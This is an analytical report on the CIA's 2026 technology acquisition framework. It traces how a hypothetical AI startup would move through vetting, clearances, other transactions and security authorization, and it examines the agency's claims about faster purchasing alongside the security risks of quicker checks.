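# The CIA's 2026 Acquisition Framework and Its Adoption of AI

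## Why did it take the CIA years to buy new technology?

On February 9, 2026, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) announced a new acquisition framework, a set of rules and procedures for buying technology from American companies faster. Later that month, an agency official said the CIA had hundreds of artificial intelligence (AI) projects underway and was entering the "scale phase" of adoption, moving AI from trials into its officers' daily work. This expansion depends on faster buying, because private companies build most of the strongest AI, and an agency that takes years to buy software will be using old AI.

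### What the CIA does and why it buys from companies

The law gives the director of the CIA four duties, which Senator Tom Cotton read out at a Senate Intelligence Committee confirmation hearing in January 2025 (*Open Hearing*, 2025). The director must collect foreign intelligence, evaluate and distribute it, direct the collection of intelligence from human sources abroad, and do whatever other intelligence work the president orders. In practice, officers recruit foreigners who know secrets, analysts piece together what the secrets mean, and the agency occasionally carries out a covert operation.

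All of this depends on technology. The nominee at that hearing was John Ratcliffe, a former congressman and director of national intelligence, who became CIA director the same month. He listed technology for almost every office in the agency, including gadgets for the officers who run spies, cyber tools, software for the support staff, and language models for the analysts. Technology also makes the agency's work harder, because cameras, phone records and other digital traces make it difficult for an officer to meet a source unseen. Intelligence officials call this problem ubiquitous technical surveillance.

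During the Cold War, the government and its contractors developed much of this equipment for the government's own use. Commercial companies have since moved ahead in most of the fields that matter, and the CIA now relies on contractors, commercial data and, for much of its computing, commercial cloud services. Other agencies are in a similar position. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, covers the AI projects that federal agencies in general, rather than the CIA, reported for 2025. Where agencies said who had built a system, contractors were involved in about 63 percent of projects, and in 72 percent of those fully deployed.

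The CIA is interested in AI largely because it collects so much data. Ratcliffe told the senators that intelligence agencies spend so long sifting data that they can miss the important information in it, and that AI could let them spend less time looking for intelligence and more time using it. The two most relevant kinds of AI system are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language, and AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as search or code.

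### A startup's path to a CIA network

A hypothetical twelve-person company has built software to transcribe and search foreign-language recordings, and has enough investor money to last eighteen months. Around 2020, it would have followed the usual federal process to sell to the CIA, though inside the agency the order of the steps could vary and some could overlap.

The process starts before the company knows about it, when a CIA office finds that its analysts cannot keep up with the recordings and writes a requirement, a statement of what it needs. A contracting officer, the official with the legal power to commit the government's money, helps the office decide how to buy. The office also needs funding. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year in question, so officials have to guess what AI will be able to do by then, which Brookings calls difficult "if not impossible".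 An office that discovers its need too late must take money from something else or wait for the next budget, and an eighteen-month wait is as long as the startup has existed. Federal technologists who doubt that their bosses will back an experiment also tend to make the conventional choice, which is rarely an unknown company of twelve people.

Next the agency looks for sellers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for purchases by US federal agencies, ordinarily requires an agency to advertise what it wants and let companies compete. The CIA needs the rulebook's exceptions for secrets, because a public notice seeking transcription software for one dialect would reveal to a foreign government where the agency was listening. So the startup may never hear of the purchase, while a large contractor with people already working inside the agency probably will.

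The company could also contact the CIA unprompted. *Technology Collaboration*, the agency's current guide for businesses, lists six routes, from an in-house research laboratory to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and provides a contact form. The agency promises to reply within 45 days if it is interested. A founder who hears nothing cannot tell whether the product was unsuitable or the right office never saw the message.

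Once an office takes an interest, the startup has to deal with the FAR, which ran to more than 2,000 pages before the government began rewriting it in 2025. The rules cover how an agency compares bids, which costs a contractor may charge, who owns the resulting data and which clauses a contract must contain. Most of them exist to prevent favouritism and waste. Any one rule is fairly easy to follow, but following all of them takes specialists, whom big contractors employ and startups don't. The CIA has its own legal powers to depart from parts of the FAR, but these help a startup only when an official chooses to use them.

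Next, the agency vets the vendor, checking its ownership, finances, staff and security before doing business with it. Under the FAR, a contracting officer must find that a company has the money, capacity and integrity to do the job. A company can qualify without past government contracts, but a startup that loses money every month has more to explain than an established firm. An intelligence agency will also want to know who the investors are, where the programmers live and whose code the product contains. One foreign partner in a venture fund could delay the purchase. The new framework's promise of "centralized" vetting suggests that different parts of the CIA had been running these checks separately. If so, a company might have had to answer the same questions more than once.

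Then the startup's people and premises need approval. A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. Getting one for CIA work usually requires a long questionnaire, a background investigation and often a polygraph. As a rule, only US citizens are eligible, so a startup may have to leave its best engineer off the project if that person isn't a US citizen. The company also needs a facility clearance, which is a finding that the whole firm, including its owners and senior managers, can be trusted with classified information.

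Security clearances pose a circular problem for small companies. A firm cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the sponsor needs a concrete reason, usually a contract. But without the clearance, the firm cannot read the classified part of the requirement it would be bidding on. For the most sensitive work, it also needs a secure room, built to government specifications and open to inspection, which it has to pay for before it has earned anything. Many small companies avoid these problems by working under a large cleared contractor, but they give up part of the price and lose most of their contact with the people who will use the product. In its summary of a 2026 speech by Ratcliffe, the trade outlet ExecutiveGov said that security restrictions and a lack of coordination had hindered the agency's work with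 companies.

Awarding the contract takes months more. The startup writes a proposal, the agency scores it against its rivals, and the two sides settle the price and the rights to the software. A losing bidder may protest to the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, which has 100 days to decide, and work is normally on hold until it does. A large contractor can move its team to another job during the wait, but the startup has no other job for its team.

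After a contract is signed, analysts still can't use the software until it has an authority to operate, the formal security approval required to run on an agency's network. Engineers describe the system and the data it will handle, then choose the safeguards it must have from a government catalogue. The company shows that its product has them, assessors test the product and report their findings, and a senior official weighs the remaining risk and grants or refuses approval. A startup's software probably runs on a commercial cloud and changes every week, but the CIA's classified networks are separate from the public internet. The startup must therefore rebuild its product to run without the company's servers, and a large update may later reopen the review. Approval at one agency also does not automatically apply at another.

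AI makes this last step harder. When an ordinary database gives an odd result, an administrator can trace the logic line by line, but an AI system's reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce, which Brookings notes complicates an audit. An AI product piloted today may also become obsolete before it reaches wide use.

The CIA (2026) therefore measures the whole process under its new framework, from defining a mission requirement to receiving operating authority. Ratcliffe has said that the old process often took three years or more, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. A delay that long can leave the agency with an outdated product, while the startup may run out of money or turn to customers that pay sooner, such as banks that buy transcription software.

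Each of these steps has a purpose. A hostile government would want to own a small CIA supplier or slip malicious code into the supplier's product. But the checks happened one after another, often in different offices, and nobody was responsible for the total time they took.

### In-Q-Tel

The CIA had seen part of this problem by 1999, when it launched In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that backs startups useful to US intelligence. Unlike a contracting officer, In-Q-Tel's staff can tour companies, form a view of a product in weeks and sign an ordinary commercial agreement. The firm typically takes a small stake and pays the company to adapt its product for government use. Founders don't have to master the FAR to reach such a deal, and they don't have to guess what a secretive agency wants, because In-Q-Tel has already asked the agency.

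In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment firm, would have helped the imaginary startup through the early part of the path. It would have found the company, examined it and given it some money to keep operating. Its stake would also have reassured other investors that there was a government market for the product.

An investment from In-Q-Tel would not have given the company a customer. The CIA writes that it works with In-Q-Tel to "find and assess" startups, but an office inside the agency still had to want the finished product, have a budget for it, sign a contract and take the software through security review. If the officer who had asked for the product changed posts halfway through, the startup might have no buyer even after a successful trial. In-Q-Tel could not prevent this because it controlled only its own money, not the budget of a CIA office.

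Other agencies have trouble at the same point. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of federal AI projects with a recorded deployment stage were still pilots or had not yet been deployed. It sees this as a sign that the field is growing rapidly. That may be right, but many stalled trials would produce the same figure.

### Attempts at reform before 2026

In May 2021, Margaret Augustine, then the CIA's procurement chief, described an earlier overhaul to the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an association that brings together intelligence agencies and their contractors. INSA's *Innovative Changes Enhancing CIA Acquisition* (2021) lists the five aims of the strategic framework her office had drawn up: build and keep a skilled acquisition workforce, work more closely with the offices that need the goods, improve purchasing systems, run programmes with less cost and delay,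 and buy from a wider range of companies.

Augustine was looking forward to two improvements that give an idea of the agency's starting point: a paperless system that would hold all its acquisition records in one place, and a project called Gray Magic that would let it exchange messages with suppliers at the secret level. The news site ClearanceJobs headlined its story "CIA Finally Hangs Up the Last Classified Fax Machine". During the pandemic, the office had lowered the classification of some work so that people could do it elsewhere.

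These changes were sensible, but most helped companies that already worked with the CIA. A firm without a clearance can't use a secret-level message link, for example. The goal of widening the supplier base did address startups' difficulties, but INSA's account of the talk doesn't mention facility clearances or the security review of software, which could delay a new company considerably. Augustine said the office's greatest challenge was recruiting and keeping enough procurement staff. CIA contracting officers handle a purchase from beginning to end, so a shortage of them slows every stage.

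William Burns, who ran the agency from March 2021 to January 2025, had been in office for two months when Augustine spoke, so part of this work must predate him. Most of Burns's own changes were in other areas. He set up one mission centre for China and another for technology and transnational threats, and created the post of chief technology officer. In his written answers to the Senate committee, *Additional Prehearing Questions for John L. Ratcliffe*, Ratcliffe (2025) commended Burns for speeding up security processing and sharply cutting the time it took to bring in new officers. Ratcliffe was referring to the CIA's own staff, not to contractors waiting for clearances.

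Ratcliffe's confirmation hearing has come to be seen as the start of the 2026 reform. According to Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption*, he stressed there that the agency had to accelerate and modernise how it procures technology. The transcript of the open session only partly supports this. Ratcliffe said that as innovation moved from the public to the private sector over the decades, "the CIA has struggled to keep pace", a passage that also appears in his prepared statement (Ratcliffe, 2025). He also told Senator Todd Young that collaboration with private companies needed to deepen, and illustrated what it could achieve by saying that only the United States could "parallel park a 200-foot rocket booster".

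In open session, Ratcliffe did not blame the way the CIA buys technology. Contracts, vendor vetting and software approvals did not come up, and none of the 122 written prehearing questions asked how the agency acquires its technology. He may have been more specific in the closed session later that day. The public complaint in January 2025 was that the agency had fallen behind. A CIA official blamed slow procurement a year later, when the framework came out, telling reporters that the government's timelines put obstacles in the way of innovative new companies and kept the agency from quickly getting the technology it needed.

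## What did the CIA announce in February 2026, and how does the new buying process work?

On February 9, 2026, the CIA announced the acquisition framework, along with centralized vendor vetting and a streamlined process for IT authorization, the review that ends in an authority to operate. Only one paragraph of the three-paragraph press release describes how buying will change. The agency expected the changes to "significantly reduce the time" between defining a requirement and receiving that authority, but it gave no target and did not say how long the process had been taking.

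The CIA also promised "clear pathways" for using its "unique authorities", meaning its special legal powers, to acquire essential capabilities, bring in prototypes of breakthrough technology quickly, and modernise its core systems. The agency did not define these categories, so any examples are guesses, but a translation tool already on the market might come under the first, an experimental one under the second, and the replacement of an old records system under the third.

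The release mentions neither AI nor China, but officials raised both in separate comments to reporters. Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in a statement printed by Washington Technology that the CIA was entering partnerships with startups and large companies in fields such as AI, biotechnology, financial technology and microelectronics. Ellis wanted the agency to stay ahead of "foreign adversaries" but named none. An unnamed CIA official said economic and security concerns about China were one reason the framework was needed "now more than ever". Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026) mentioned competition with China in its headline and first sentence.

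The framework therefore applies to technology purchases in general. AI companies may benefit most from it, but nothing the CIA has published suggests that the agency buys language models through a different process from laboratory instruments.

### Details the CIA has not published

Federal News Network reporter Justin Doubleday explained the two supporting processes three days later in *CIA emphasizes speed under new acquisition framework* (The Federal Drive with Terry Gerton, 2026). With centralized vetting, the CIA would check a supplier's security and performance and share the findings across the agency, so a company that had satisfied one office should not have to start again with the next. The streamlined authorization process would simplify suppliers' cybersecurity reviews.

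That is a sensible reading of the announcement, but the CIA has not explained which office does the vetting, how long a favourable result lasts, or whether other offices may insist on their own checks. It also matters whether the agency shortened its security reviews by removing duplicate paperwork or by testing less, but the press release does not include this detail.

The full framework does not appear to be public. MeriTalk's *CIA Unveils New Acquisition Framework* noted that the agency had shared no specifics about the acquisition authorities involved. As of July 2026, the CIA's list of press releases, *News and Stories*, had no later entry about the framework. Outsiders cannot look up how much money may go through each pathway, who chooses between them, or which ordinary rules each one sets aside. Doubleday said the CIA rarely gives much detail and suggested watching for industry days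 and public requests for information. He also pointed to a strategy for acquiring and integrating emerging technologies, which the 2026 Intelligence Authorization Act requires of the whole intelligence community.

### The new procurement chief

Efstathia "Effie" Fragogiannis, who became the CIA's procurement chief in November 2025, leads the overhaul. She came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, where she was director of contracts and senior procurement executive, as Edwards reported in *CIA Unveils Acquisition Framework* (2026). The Org's career profile, *Efstathia Fragogiannis*, lists October 2022 as her start date at DARPA, along with posts at the National Guard Bureau and in the Defense Department.

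Her background suggests what the CIA has in mind. DARPA often pays for things that do not exist yet, so its contracting officers cannot write detailed specifications for them. Its staff instead make heavy use of competitions and flexible agreements for prototypes. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4022* reproduces the statute that governs these agreements, which lists DARPA's director first among the officials who may sign them.

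Fragogiannis described her approach at a 2026 intelligence conference that INSA ran with another industry group. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Agencies 'Operate in the Gray' to Accelerate Acquisition* quoted her as wanting staff to be "more comfortable operating in the gray" and to rely less on "established processes that can overbuild compliance". She seems to have meant that contracting officers should use their judgment where the rules leave them a choice, instead of adding another check out of habit. She said purchases now took six months on average, and credited the faster pace partly to having fewer reviews before a decision and partly to encouraging staff to find steps they could streamline.

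On June 3, 2026, Fragogiannis appeared on the Daily Scoop podcast. FedScoop's *The CIA wants to turbocharge commercial tech buying* described this as her first interview as chief procurement officer, covering the framework, how companies could get involved and what would come next. FedScoop also said the framework gives priority to commercial products, which the February press release only implies.

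According to a machine-generated summary of the interview, she described a vendor portal, an unclassified playbook, other transactions and commercial solutions openings. Such summaries can garble what a speaker said, so the list is weaker evidence than a transcript. The CIA's website confirms that the portal exists. The playbook would presumably explain the pathways to companies without security clearances, making it the closest thing to a public version of the framework. It doesn't seem to be publicly available, although the agency may offer it to companies that register on the portal.

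### The legal powers behind the pathways

Only Congress can give an agency new contracting powers, so the "unique authorities" in the press release must be powers the CIA already had. The oldest are in the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949.

Section 3 of that act, now section 3503 of title 50 of the US Code, lets the CIA use a list of procurement powers that Congress wrote for the armed forces. Counsel Stack's *Procurement authorities* shows that the list includes the rules on open competition and their exceptions, one of which lets an agency limit the number of bidders when revealing its needs would compromise national security. The list also includes contract financing, which lets the government pay a company before the work is complete, and this could matter a good deal to a startup short of cash.

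The agency head can use these powers for one purchase or for a class of purchases, and the decision is final, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3503*. A class decision could save time if, for example, several offices wanted similar translation software, because one decision might cover them all. The agency head may delegate most of the powers to other officers, but not those on competition. Some decisions require written findings, which the CIA must keep for at least six years. It keeps them inside the agency, so a company that lost out is unlikely to see them.

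Section 8 of the act frees the CIA from the usual laws on how agencies spend government money. When the purpose is confidential, the director's signed certificate is enough to account for an expense. In its old competition rules, the agency also used this section to justify keeping its contracts out of public view.

### How the CIA used these powers in the 2000s

Those rules, which supplement the FAR, date from 2004 to 2008, and the agency released them as *Competition Requirements* (2017). The procurement chief at the time had decided that publicising all contracts, even unclassified ones, could compromise intelligence sources, methods and operations. The CIA therefore cited section 8 and invited bids from only as many companies "as is practicable under the circumstances".

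The rules required contracting officers to research the market, review what companies without clearances could do and, "when appropriate", consider the benefits of giving more of them clearances. That qualifier let an overworked officer skip the last step and invite the usual firms.

The CIA also reserved no share of its work for small companies. Most federal agencies set aside some contracts for small businesses, including separate programmes for firms with disadvantaged owners and firms in poor areas, but the CIA's rules called all three kinds of set-aside "not appropriate for use in Agency acquisitions". Existing suppliers had a further advantage, because the competition rules did not apply when an officer changed a contract within its original scope. An office that wanted a transcription feature could perhaps have added it to a large contractor's existing software contract without seeking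 other bids.

A purchase from a single company required a written justification. For a commercial product that might cost $5 million or more, the contracting officer's supervisor had to sign the justification and the agency's lawyers had to review it before the CIA could ask for a proposal. For non-commercial goods, the legal review was required starting at $3 million. If Fragogiannis has cut the number of reviews, she may have started with steps like these, although GovCIO Media & Research's account of her remarks doesn't mention any specific steps.

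These rules are nearly two decades old, and the CIA may have replaced any of them, but they show that the agency had broad freedom to buy quickly and privately long before 2026. It could invite a few companies, skip the public notice and, with a good enough reason, deal with only one. Purchases could still take years, so a lack of legal power was probably not the main cause of delay.

### Other transactions

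An other transaction is a legally binding agreement outside most ordinary federal contracting rules. The law does not define the term. In practice, officials define it as an agreement that is not a contract, grant or cooperative agreement in the usual legal sense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*. The government and the company can negotiate most of the terms, including who owns the results, without the long list of clauses the FAR would impose. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that they can also form joint ventures or consortia, or combine money from several agencies.

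An agency may use other transactions only if a statute authorizes it. The Defense Department uses them under two sections, 4021 for research and 4022 for prototypes, but neither is among the powers that section 3 of the CIA Act gives the CIA. The intelligence community has a separate authority. *Agencies Authorized to Use OT's*, a table from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, lists the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as able to use both sections. That office oversees the intelligence community, so the CIA would be using authority delegated by the director. The CIA has not published the terms of any such delegation.

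The intelligence authority covers research and prototypes. A CIA office could use it to pay a startup to adapt its software to a new dialect and test the result. But to buy 2,000 licences for a finished product, officers would need an ordinary commercial contract or a follow-on agreement after a successful prototype.

Under the Defense Department's version of Section 4022, a prototype project also usually needs a significant contribution from at least one "nontraditional" contractor, roughly a company that has not recently worked under the government's full cost-accounting rules. Without one, the participants can qualify in other ways, such as by paying at least a third of the cost. The twelve-person startup would easily count as nontraditional. A large contractor might meet the requirement by partnering with the startup, which would get the startup onto the project but leave it dependent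 on a bigger firm.

Section 4022, available on GovInfo, also requires a written determination from a senior contracting official for a Defense Department prototype expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million. A small company's first agreement would be far smaller.

### Commercial solutions openings

A commercial solutions opening is a call for companies to propose products that solve a stated problem. In a traditional purchase, officials write a detailed specification and companies bid to meet it. Here the agency might write only that its analysts can't search recordings in several rare dialects quickly enough. Companies reply by briefly describing their products. Officials invite the most promising companies to give demonstrations, ask one or more for a full proposal, and then negotiate an agreement.

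This suits AI because officials don't have to predict which technique will work best. One company may propose a large general model and another a small model for each dialect, and the agency can test both. But the proposals are harder to compare. If officials didn't set the criteria in advance, a losing company may suspect that they chose the product they liked and justified the choice afterward.

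The evidence that the CIA uses commercial solutions openings under the new framework comes from the machine-generated summary of Fragogiannis's interview. The claim is plausible because the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, runs its own openings and signs the resulting agreements under section 4022, and the CIA could do the same with the intelligence community's authority. The agency also had something similar before the framework. GovConWire reported that Juliane Gallina, then head of the CIA's digital innovation directorate, told a 2025 industry conference about Digital Hammer, a standing announcement through which newcomers could learn what the agency needed.

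An opening works best when many companies read the problem statement, which is difficult when the problem is secret. The CIA could describe the problem in general terms, as in the example above, or show a more specific version only to companies with clearances. Requiring clearances would shut out many of the startups that the agency hopes to attract.

### The startup tries again

Suppose the transcription company approaches the CIA under the new framework, again with twelve employees and enough money for eighteen months. The first step is making contact, which the CIA documents better than the later steps.

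The company can register on the unclassified version of the Acquisition Lifecycle Management Vendor Portal. The CIA's *Industry Outreach and Business Opportunities* describes the portal as industry's access point for acquisition information, new business opportunities and outreach events. But the CIA lists its industry day, which includes presentations on upcoming work, under a heading for current and prospective vendors "already cleared to conduct business with the Agency". An uncleared startup may therefore be able to learn about the CIA's needs online but not from its officials.

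The startup can also fill in the contact form, using the keyword "private-sector" to speed up the response. It receives a reference number, but the reply window is still 45 days, and waiting the full 45 days would use about a twelfth of its remaining time. A separate team, Digital Gateway, is responsible for connecting companies with the parts of the agency that might use their products, building relationships with suppliers, and explaining what the mission requires.

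Later in 2026, Ratcliffe told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that the CIA had also created an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact, according to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*. The office had already engaged with SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell, which are so large that they could probably have reached the CIA without it. Small firms have more to gain from a single contact, but FedScoop's report gives no example of one using the office and does not explain how the office divides work with Digital Gateway or the procurement office.

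The CIA had tried to connect with new vendors before. In 2025, Gallina said that the agency's Digital Futures team had introduced more than 350 new vendors to its procurement system the previous year, but that an introduction did not mean an immediate contract. GovConWire's report does not include the number of those companies that went on to make a sale, which would be more useful.

The rest of this route is mostly inference. The new office might pass the startup's details to analysts who need the product, and a contracting officer would then choose a pathway. The officer could buy the software as a commercial product if it works as it is, but a prototype agreement would make more sense if it needs months of adaptation. The framework may include guidance on this choice, which would save the time an officer might otherwise spend persuading lawyers and managers to accept an unfamiliar type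 of agreement.

The office still has to find the money, and the CIA announced no change to its budgeting. Tammy Griffith, the senior acquisition executive at the National Security Agency (NSA), described a related problem at the conference where Fragogiannis spoke. The fiscal year begins on October 1, but Congress often passes only temporary funding at first. Software companies usually want payment for a full year, which is difficult for an agency with less than three months of funding. The NSA has moved some award dates to January, when it is more likely to have its full budget. The CIA could do the same, but a startup that was ready in October would have to wait.

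Meanwhile, the startup would go through the central vetting process, which the CIA has confirmed exists. If offices share the findings, as Doubleday's account suggests, the startup benefits most when a second office wants its software. On the first sale, centralization helps only if the central team works faster than the individual offices did. If that team has too few staff, it could delay purchases across the whole agency.

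Security clearances may remain the largest obstacle for a startup. The announcement did not mention them, and vetting a vendor is a different process from granting a facility clearance. The startup probably still needs a sponsor, and it needs a secure room for the most sensitive work. A prototype agreement might let it postpone these requirements. For instance, it could first show that its software works on foreign radio broadcasts, which anyone can record, and apply for clearances only after the CIA decides to continue. No public source confirms that the framework arranges prototypes this way.

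If the startup wins a prototype agreement, its rivals have fewer ways to delay the work. The Government Accountability Office generally does not hear protests against the award of an other transaction, though it will consider whether an agency was entitled to use one. If the startup won an ordinary commercial contract instead, rivals could protest the award and the startup would have to wait for a decision.

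The software then needs its authority to operate. The CIA has promised a streamlined process but has not described it. Reviewers might accept evidence from another agency's assessment, or approve a secure platform once and examine only the new software that runs on it. The Directorate of Mission Systems may be responsible for the process. Ratcliffe created it by reorganising the old digital innovation directorate, and it now concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. Under the 2005 rules, the CIA's chief information officer decided which IT products went on an approved list for use on the agency's networks. If a similar list still exists, getting on it could help the startup more than its first contract, because other offices would have one less reason to refuse the product.

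Section 4022 lets the Defense Department move from a prototype to production without another competition, but only if it chose the original company competitively and the prototype succeeded. If the intelligence version works the same way, a contracting officer who skips the competition to save a few weeks on the prototype may have to hold one before analysts can have the finished software. By then, the startup could be close to running out of money.

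## Is the CIA buying faster, and does speed weaken security checks?

CIA officials say new suppliers now wait months instead of years. On June 30, 2026, Ratcliffe told the Amazon Web Services conference that the agency had made "nearly 400 acquisitions in just 6 months", which would once have taken several years. He wanted most purchases to take six months or less. Deputy Director Ellis gave a newer figure at a cybersecurity conference on September 8. According to *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* (Otto, 2026), the agency had set a six-month target and completed more than 400 purchases within that period.

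Otto's wording could mean that each of the 400 purchases took less than six months, or that the CIA finished 400 purchases within a six-month period, possibly including a few that had taken years. Only the first reading would mean that all 400 met the target.

Officials also differ on how long the old process took. Ellis said the CIA took two to three years on average to bring new technology into use. Ratcliffe's prepared text, in the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), gives an average of "as long as 24 months" to acquire technology "at the enterprise level", followed by at least nine months of security assessment. That adds up to 33 months, which The Record rounded to nearly three years, but Ratcliffe also said the process often took three years or more.

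These figures are fairly close, but Ratcliffe's average of "as long as" 24 months could be a true average or the worst case. Insurance Journal (2026) treated it as a maximum. "Enterprise level" presumably refers to agency-wide systems, which would be among the CIA's slowest purchases. If the 400 purchases include software licences for single offices, comparing them with the 33-month figure makes the improvement look bigger than it is.

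A fall from 33 months to six is a cut of about 82 percent if the six months include the security assessment. The CIA's February promise covered the whole process, up to operating authority. In June, however, Ratcliffe's target was for "acquisitions", and Ellis compared the old time for bringing technology into use with a new target for acquiring it. If the six months cover only the purchase, the comparable old figure is 24 months and the cut is 75 percent. If a nine-month assessment still follows, the full process takes 15 months, 55 percent less than before. The transcription startup, with money for 18 months, would then have three months' cash left when analysts first used its product, compared with 12 months' if the six months included the assessment.

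### Problems with counting finished purchases

Ratcliffe spoke 141 days after the CIA announced the framework. Any purchase that began and ended in that time took less than five months, so it automatically met the target. Slower purchases were still unfinished, so the count could not include them.

Suppose the CIA started 100 purchases on launch day, 40 that would take four months and 60 that would take two years. Every purchase finished by June 30 would have been fast, even though most of the 100 would miss the target badly. It would be fairer for the CIA to follow all the purchases begun in a given month and report how many were finished six months later. It could have done this for its February purchases by the end of August, but Otto's account of Ellis's remarks a week later doesn't include that figure.

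The count may also include purchases that started before the framework existed. FedScoop said the 400 acquisitions were made since the launch, while MeriTalk said they were made under the framework in the past six months. MeriTalk's description can't be literally true, because six months before June 30 was the end of December, about 40 days before the framework was announced. Fragogiannis had been in her job since November and may have sped up some of the January purchases, though some of them had probably been underway for a long time.

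Even a reliable count of finished purchases would be weak evidence of how long each one took. An agency that starts 800 purchases a year and spends three years on each will eventually finish 400 every six months. Ratcliffe's remark that 400 acquisitions used to take several years is therefore mostly about volume. If "several" means three, the CIA has gone from about 130 purchases a year to a rate of about 800. Quicker procedures alone probably wouldn't produce a sixfold rise, especially since the agency's procurement chief complained in 2021 of trouble finding staff. Smaller purchases might explain some of the rise, but the CIA has not published earlier totals to compare.

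The September figure is lower than the June pace would suggest. At that pace, the total would have reached about 550 by September 8 if the first 400 purchases took six months, or about 600 if the count began at the launch. "More than 400" is true of either total, but an official would probably have given the higher number. Ellis may have reused the June figure or counted only purchases that met the target. Buying may also have slowed, although federal agencies usually buy more as the fiscal year nears its end on September 30.

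Fragogiannis's claim that purchases now take six months on average is also hard to reconcile with the June speech. A few very slow purchases pull an average up, so if the average were six months, most purchases would probably take less. Yet in his prepared text, Ratcliffe described the CIA as still "moving towards" the goal of completing most acquisitions within six months.

The CIA has not disclosed what it bought, what the purchases were worth, how many went to new suppliers, or how many attempts failed or remain unfinished. An "acquisition" could be a $20,000 licence renewal or a $200 million data system. Some purchases have quite likely become much faster, since three senior officials have put the new timeline at around six months and the agency had plenty of duplicated work to remove. But the public figures don't support the claim that a typical purchase now takes six months from start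 to finish.

### What faster checks can miss

Bennet (2026) wrote in *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* that Ratcliffe credited centralized vetting with helping to shorten the process. In his prepared speech, Ratcliffe credited removing "cumbersome red tape" and delegating decisions "to the lowest possible level", and did not mention vetting. The security risks depend on which of these changes saved the time.

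Removing repeated checks should be fairly safe. If the startup has already given one office a full list of its investors, a second office learns little by asking for the same list. A central team could catch more than separate offices would. For example, it would notice if the same foreign fund had money in three suppliers, whereas three separate offices might each treat the investment as a minor matter.

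The drawback is that every office then relies on the same judgment, including its mistakes. A favourable finding also goes out of date. The startup might pass in March, then sell a fifth of its shares to a new investor in October. Unless somebody repeats the check, other offices will keep relying on the March result.

A company's ownership is hard to establish even once. In a public comment on Pentagon procurement, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, noted that contractors have historically had to disclose only their "immediate" or "highest-level" owners, which it argued can hide foreign ties (FDD, 2026). For example, if a startup's immediate owner were an American holding company that belonged to an offshore fund with an American parent, the form would name only the two American companies. FDD added that subcontractors have not had to register with the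 government as prime contractors do. The CIA's own vetting may go deeper, and for secret work it almost certainly does, but the agency has not published its standards.

A trustworthy company can also sell compromised software. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company that made network-management software. The hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers, used the code to get into nine federal agencies. Checks on SolarWinds's owners and finances would not have caught the tampering, because the company was itself a victim.

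Reusing a security approval carries similar risks. If another agency has tested the startup's software, the CIA can save weeks by accepting that agency's evidence for the same version in the same setup. But the CIA might connect the software to more sensitive data or give it wider network access than the original testers examined. The software may also have changed since the test.

The original test has to be good too, because an agency that accepts a certificate also accepts any weakness in the process behind it. DoD OIG's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) is a warning from the Pentagon's inspector general about a programme that certifies commercial products for use in national security systems. The concerns arose during an audit of how the Defense Department had dealt with vulnerabilities in Ivanti's remote-access software. The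 public version is redacted, but the subject alone is a reason for care.

Delegating purchasing decisions also gives small offices some incentive to accept too much risk. The analysts who need transcription software know best whether it works, and they are the ones held up by delays, but a compromised supplier could harm the whole agency. This matters less if the CIA has delegated only the choice of product and left security approval with specialists, though Ratcliffe did not make that distinction.

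The CIA also has not explained what happened during the old nine-month assessment. If a product spent seven of those months waiting for an assessor and two being tested, the agency could cut the wait without reducing the testing. If testing took up most of the nine months, a much shorter assessment would have to skip some tests or rely on better tools.

### Audits of fast buying at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has more experience with quick purchasing than the CIA has made public, and auditors have examined some of the Pentagon's work. Congress first let DARPA use agreements called other transactions in 1989. The Defense Department committed $1.8 billion through such agreements for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

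The agreements seem to save time. Space Force officials told GAO that using one had cut two to three months from a supplier selection process they had expected to take five months. Companies gave oral presentations under simpler rules. This saving was in only one stage of one purchase.

Auditors had much more trouble finding out what the fast purchases led to. The department could not reliably tell how many prototypes had gone into production. For its fiscal 2023 report to Congress, staff compiled by hand a list meant to cover standard production contracts that grew out of prototype agreements. GAO found that only seven of the 48 entries were standard production contracts. Most of the others were prototype or production agreements that belonged in other categories. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the request for data. The CIA's count of 400 acquisitions may be more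 careful, but no outside auditor has publicly checked it.

The records also sometimes didn't show who was doing the work. About half of the money for prototype agreements went through consortia, which are groups of companies usually managed by a nonprofit. In 395 of the 2,431 records GAO examined, staff had listed the manager as the supplier instead of the company doing the work. Contracting officers often had the right name in their own files. But the error could be serious for a central vetting team, which might clear the manager and never look at the company writing the code.

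A quick agreement can also lead to a slow project. In 2018, the Pentagon signed a prototype agreement for the National Background Investigation Services, a computer system to support background checks for security clearances, and planned to deploy it fully in 2019. After several delays, the agency responsible signed a production agreement in 2021, and by April 2025 it had committed $324 million. GAO had earlier found that the agency lacked a reliable schedule or cost estimate. If the CIA counts signed agreements as acquisitions, it would count a project like this as a success as soon as the first agreement was signed.

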